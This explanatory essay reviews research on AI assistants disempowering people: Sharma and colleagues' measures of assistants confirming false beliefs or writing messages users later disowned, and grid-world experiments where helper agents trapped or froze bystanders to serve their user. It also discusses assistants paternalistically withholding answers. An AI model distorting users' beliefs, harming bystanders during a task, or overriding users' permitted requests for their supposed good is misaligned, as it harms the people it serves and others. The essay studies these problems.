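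Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is different from losing options. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is empowered in this sense. Someone who sends their partner an assistant-written message that doesn't express what they feel is disempowered, even though they could have written their own. Measures based on discrete choice or channel capacity would show no loss in the second case.

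The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody values. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". A conversation would count as severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion, or if the user routinely left moral judgements to it. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the rating a human gave.

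| What the conversations showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |
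| Signs that somebody had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that somebody had acted against their values | 0.018% |

The last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so. Those who did come back said things like "it wasn't me" about messages the assistant had written. The results also come from one company's assistant, and most of the conversations used a model that newer ones have since replaced.

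In most of these cases, users asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?") or exact wording for a message, the assistant provided it, and the users rarely objected. Because they consented, this isn't paternalism. But an assistant could prevent some of the harm by refusing, which makes paternalism tempting.

### Why people approve

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

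Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. People's approval in the moment may be a poor guide to what is good for them in the long run. Alternatively, people may have a robust desire to defer to others, as patients do with doctors. They consider deference disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values.

The first explanation is more convincing for beliefs, because conversations in which somebody had adopted a false belief also had above-average approval, and few people want to defer to an assistant that misleads them. The second is more plausible for actions. Somebody who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to have the assistant write them and may never regret it. Approval was well below average when there were signs that somebody had acted against their values, but this is partly because regret counted as one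 of those signs.

The ratings can't settle the matter, because each one applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 per prompt barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Training with such a model may therefore not make the problem worse, but it is unlikely to solve it.

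Training an assistant directly against disempowerment could also make it paternalistic. In this test, giving a direct answer to someone who asked for a moral judgement counted as disempowering, while sending them back to their own values did not. An assistant trained to do well on the test might withhold its opinion for people's own good, never telling someone whether they had been rude to their sister, however often they asked.

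Developers can also write down what they want in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which Sharma and colleagues mention are often used to generate training examples. Written rules still have to deal with the same conflict between autonomy and long-term wellbeing. Suppose a user asks for the tenth time in a day what to text their partner. A rule that put autonomy first would have the assistant write the text, while one that put long-term wellbeing first might have it ask what the user wants to say. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, so the assistant could write the text and also ask whether the user is happy relying on it this way.

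They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety they would put before empowerment. Dworkin mentions a possible justification for this. People know they can become depressed, so they might all agree in advance to brief interventions to prevent suicide.

### How each approach can answer the charge

The best defence of inference is that a helper can learn how much somebody minds being overruled. Suppose serving the right wish is worth 1, serving the wrong one is worth 0, and being overruled subtracts k in either case. If b is the probability that the person wants to give up biscuits, the helper should refuse a request for them only if b − k > 1 − b, or b > (1 + k) / 2. For someone with k = 0.8, the threshold is 0.90. After one request b was 0.83, so the helper would give this person the biscuits the first time they ask.

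The same helper can recognise that somebody wants to spend their savings or take a vow, and help them do it. It can also hold people to a longer-term goal if they have asked it to. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people consent to from goals that somebody else defines or enforces for them. Some people may want an assistant that follows instructions, and others one that supports their long-term development, but the choice should be theirs either way. If the person has agreed to the guidance, Dworkin's second condition for paternalism, lack of consent, is not met.

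This defence is weaker when the helper infers the agreement as well as the goal. It also treats the person's right to decide as one more factor to weigh, so a sufficiently confident helper can override it. Mill thought a person's own way of living was best "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could have planned a better one. Kantians often go further and hold that nobody may override an adult's decision for that adult's own good.

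Option-widening is simpler to defend because the helper doesn't need the power to obstruct people. A designer could let it unlock doors but not close them or block the way, and could leave the person in control of the spacecraft and of the button that destroys the helper. If people can ignore the options it adds, it doesn't interfere with them, so it doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition for paternalism. The helper also doesn't infer what people really want, so it has no basis for overriding a request in favour of a supposed deeper preference.

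The restriction rules out some useful help. The helper couldn't hold somebody back from the damaged bridge, or lock up the biscuits for a person who had asked it to. If someone told it to choose for them, it would still leave the cupboard open and four items to pick from, though they could ask somebody else.

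## One person's options at other people's expense

The helper at the cupboard could affect only one person, but a robot that works for a nurse shares the hospital's corridors with patients, visitors and other staff. Suppose a pile of boxes has shut the nurse in a storeroom. The robot can push the boxes left into an empty alcove, or right, where they block the door of a patient's room. Either way, the nurse can then reach eight rooms, so the nurse's empowerment rises from 0 to 3 bits. The patient could also reach eight rooms before the push, so the patient's empowerment stays at 3 bits if the boxes go left but falls to 0 if they go right.

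A robot that counts only the nurse's options has no reason to choose the alcove. If the corridor is too narrow for two people to pass, it even has a reason to choose the patient's door, because a patient who can't come out can't get in the nurse's way.

The patient here is a bystander, someone the helper affects but doesn't serve. Users often depend on bystanders. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, cite Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots. He thinks patients won't use a device regularly unless it also makes their caregiver's life a lot easier.

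### Measuring the harm

Yang and colleagues revised their paper in 2026 and retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They say a helper disempowers a bystander if the bystander's estimated empowerment over time is lower than it would be with a reference helper, such as one that acts at random.

The result depends on which reference helper the robot is compared with. When boxes already block the patient's door and the reference helper would also leave them there, a robot that ignores them hasn't disempowered the patient, even if it could easily have moved them.

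Yang and colleagues also proved conditions under which small trade-offs add up to disempowerment. A trade-off here is an action that gives the user more empowerment, and the bystander less, than some alternative would. Suppose the helper makes four more of these trade-offs than the reference helper, and each takes at least 0.5 bits from the bystander. If everything else it does differently gives back at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains, so the important question is whether helpers learn to make such trade-offs.

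### Disempower-Grid

To find out, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds with a user, a bystander, a helper and some boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. They aren't competing, since neither one's reward depends on the other's and both can stand on the same goal square.

In four hand-designed grids, the researchers trained helpers to increase one of four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance proxy, discrete choice or entropic choice. With every measure, the helper disempowered the bystander in all four grids. The bystander's reward fell too, which matters because a loss of empowerment alone might only mean losing options nobody wants.

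In one grid, the helper pushed a box into a hallway and shut the bystander in. The user would have benefited just as much if the helper had stepped aside. The helper could have pulled the box back, but it had no reason to. A helper that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, the helper could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did this more often as training went on. It got no reward for freezing anyone, but people in these grids can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander may have been easier for the user to avoid.

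The researchers then kept the walls and boxes of one grid and moved the goals around, which gave 110 layouts. The helper that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the helper from pushing the box across.

All 110 layouts contained the same narrow hallway, so the revised paper also tests procedurally generated grids. Depending on what the helper could do, helpers that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27–56% of these grids, while helpers that pursued the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49–96%.

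These percentages don't estimate how often a robot would cause such harm in a real home. The program that generated the grids searched for places where boxes could trap the user, and it kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The bystander therefore started with a clear route that the helper could block. The users and bystanders were also simulated and followed a fixed method for finding short paths, whereas a real patient might shout or ask the robot to move the boxes.

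### Does knowing the goal prevent it?

The higher figures are for what Yang and colleagues call goal inference, but the researchers gave this helper the user's goal, so a wrong guess can't explain its harm to bystanders. More likely, neither kind of helper had an incentive to take the bystander into account, since both earned reward only for what happened to the user.

The two helpers may differ because one that widens the user's options tends to open up the whole grid, which also helps the bystander move around, while one that clears a path to a single goal can leave the boxes anywhere else. If so, an inferring helper might do less harm when it is uncertain about the goal, because it would keep several routes open, but the tests don't cover that case.

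### Counting the bystander too

The simplest remedy is to train the helper on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The same researchers reported in a 2025 conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, that extensions of this kind let an assistant empower one person without harming another.

In the full paper, Yang and colleagues tried the sum in the 106 layouts where the original helper had done harm. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward than with a helper that ignored the bystander. In one layout that the paper shows in detail, both people still did better than with a helper that acted at random. The helper must also know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult in a busy hospital.

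A plain sum doesn't rule out reducing one person's options to increase another's, either. If blocking the patient's door takes the nurse from 1 bit to 4 and the patient from 1 bit to 0, the sum rises from 2 to 4, so the robot would still block the door unless it had a better way to help the nurse.

### Adding up power across people

Heitzig and Potham designed a total that resists this kind of exchange. It starts from each person's individual power, I_h(s), which measures how well they could reach their possible goals:

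P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)), with ξ greater than 0.

Each person contributes a penalty of 2^(−ξI), and P is higher when the penalties add up to less. The table gives the penalties for ξ = 2.

| Goals the person can choose among and reach for certain | Individual power | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1/16 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1/64 |

A person's first bit of power reduces their penalty by 0.75 and their second by less than 0.2, so the helper gains most by helping people who have little power. If two people have 2 bits each, their penalties add up to 0.125. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, they add up to 0.27, although the two people have 4 bits in total in both cases.

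As with individual power, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Everybody counts equally, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Someone with unlimited power adds no penalty, so the helper has little to gain by making powerful people more powerful.

The parameter ξ determines how strongly the formula protects a person's last bit, which is the difference between having two options and having one. Suppose ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit each. Their penalties add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1. If the helper takes away one person's bit to give the others more options, that person's penalty alone is 1. The other three penalties stay above zero however powerful those people become, so the exchange always raises the total penalty.

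If one person loses their last bit, no gain to k others who start with 1 bit each can make up for it when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For ξ = 2, this holds for up to three others.

With four others, the exchange can be worthwhile. The five people's penalties initially total 1.25. Taking one person's last bit raises that person's penalty to 1, but the total still falls below 1.25 once the other four have more than 2 bits each. The helper would therefore remove one person's only real choice to give four others five options each instead of two. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20, and the least powerful people would then determine almost everything the helper did.

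The guarantee also assumes that the others already have 1 bit. Suppose the nurse is trapped with 0 bits, the patient has 1 bit, and there is no alcove. Freeing the nurse by blocking the patient's door gives the nurse 3 bits and leaves the patient with none. The total falls from 1.25 to about 1.02, so the robot blocks the door. With an alcove, the total would be 0.27 and the robot would push the boxes there instead. The users in Disempower-Grid generally start out trapped as well, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the situation in which Yang and colleagues found the harm.

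Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. It is rather weak as a right, though, because most people would not expect their right to leave a room to lapse when a fourth person stood to benefit.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* sets ξ to 1, which keeps the helper from taking a person's last bit of power when only one other person would gain. People with many options get less protection. At this setting, the helper could take one of somebody's 20 options if that gave two more to another person who had 20, or five more to someone who had 40. The paper's only experiment had one simulated person, so it didn't test how the helper would divide power among several.

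The formula also gives the user no priority, so a robot that a nurse bought would work as hard for the patient as for the nurse. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which the helper serves its own user, perhaps by inferring their goals, but avoids actions that would reduce total power in the long run. This seems closer to what people would want from a personal assistant. But it protects only total power, so one bystander could still lose a great deal of theirs.

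Some philosophers doubt that anyone should add up freedom across people. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* points out that if abolishing slavery increased slaves' freedom and reduced slaveowners' freedom, it isn't clear how to subtract one from the other. Heitzig and Potham's formula would favour abolition, because the slaves had so little power. But it would still count the owners' lost control over other people as a loss, and one can reasonably object that they were never entitled to that control.

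### What a helper owes a bystander

On the least demanding view, a helper only has to avoid interfering with bystanders. They didn't ask for help, and the helper can usually leave them alone without knowing their goals. It can then devote its effort to its user. Garnett (2022) describes a strict version of liberty as non-interference, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes and requires only that nothing physically prevents a person from acting. Even by this standard, the robot that blocks the patient's door takes away some of the patient's liberty.

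But almost any action prevents somebody from doing something. A robot that stands in a corridor keeps everyone else from standing in that spot. A rule against interference therefore needs a way to decide which obstructions are wrong, and the usual way is to ask who has a right to what.

Rights may not be enough to protect other people's options either. *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (Mack, 2009) defends a limit on what people may do with their property. The limit descends from John Locke's condition that anyone who takes unowned land must leave enough for others. It forbids people to severely disable others' powers to interact with the world, as *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (Rodgers, 2021) explains. Someone who bought all the land around a neighbour's house would not be allowed to shut the neighbour in.

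Mack bases this limit on people's ownership of themselves. *The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critique, argues that self-ownership can't support it. Rodgers finds the limit plausible but thinks it needs a baseline, which is what people could have done in the natural, unowned world. Yang and colleagues need their reference helper for a similar reason.

Mack's limit amounts to a small duty to preserve other people's options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, go further and interpret "do no harm" in terms of the options available in the environment. This interpretation suits a helper that knows even less about bystanders' goals than about its user's.

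An agent can also preserve another's options at little loss to itself. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two agents need the only key to a factory and lose a point for every time step. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the other scores −123. If it returns the key, its own score drops by one point to −25 and the other's rises to −33. The first agent will therefore return the key even if it gives the other's score only about a ninetieth of the weight it gives its own.

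The case for satisfying bystanders' preferences is that people can mind things that don't reduce their options. In another of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, the shortest path to an exit runs through somebody's garden. If anyone walks through, the owner can still do everything they could before but loses 20 points. A helper that only preserved options would have no reason to go around the garden.

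Satisfying one bystander's preferences can harm others, though. When Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the owner's reward ten times the weight of the helper's own, the helper spent 50 points on a fence, and a third agent had to take a longer route. They acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If so, a bystander whose rewards are on a larger scale could get a fence to prevent a minor annoyance.

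A helper that can compare preferences still has to decide how to combine them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show this with several agents who take turns playing with a doll. A helper that maximises the others' average reward leaves the doll close to most of them. One that considers the worst case moves it closer to whoever is furthest away. If the helper only has to avoid making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would disadvantage one agent.

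Sher (2018), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, would count both options and preferences. Sher values freedom partly because it helps people get what they prefer and partly for its own sake. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Sher puts questions about how to allocate rights and freedoms on a par with those about how well people's wants are satisfied.

A robot in a hospital corridor may be able to decide how much weight to give the patient and the nurse from what it knows about the patient. If the patient is asleep and the nurse urgently needs to get out, the robot could reasonably block the patient's door for a minute, because the patient loses only options they don't want to use. If the robot knows nothing about the patient, it should assume that they may want to leave.
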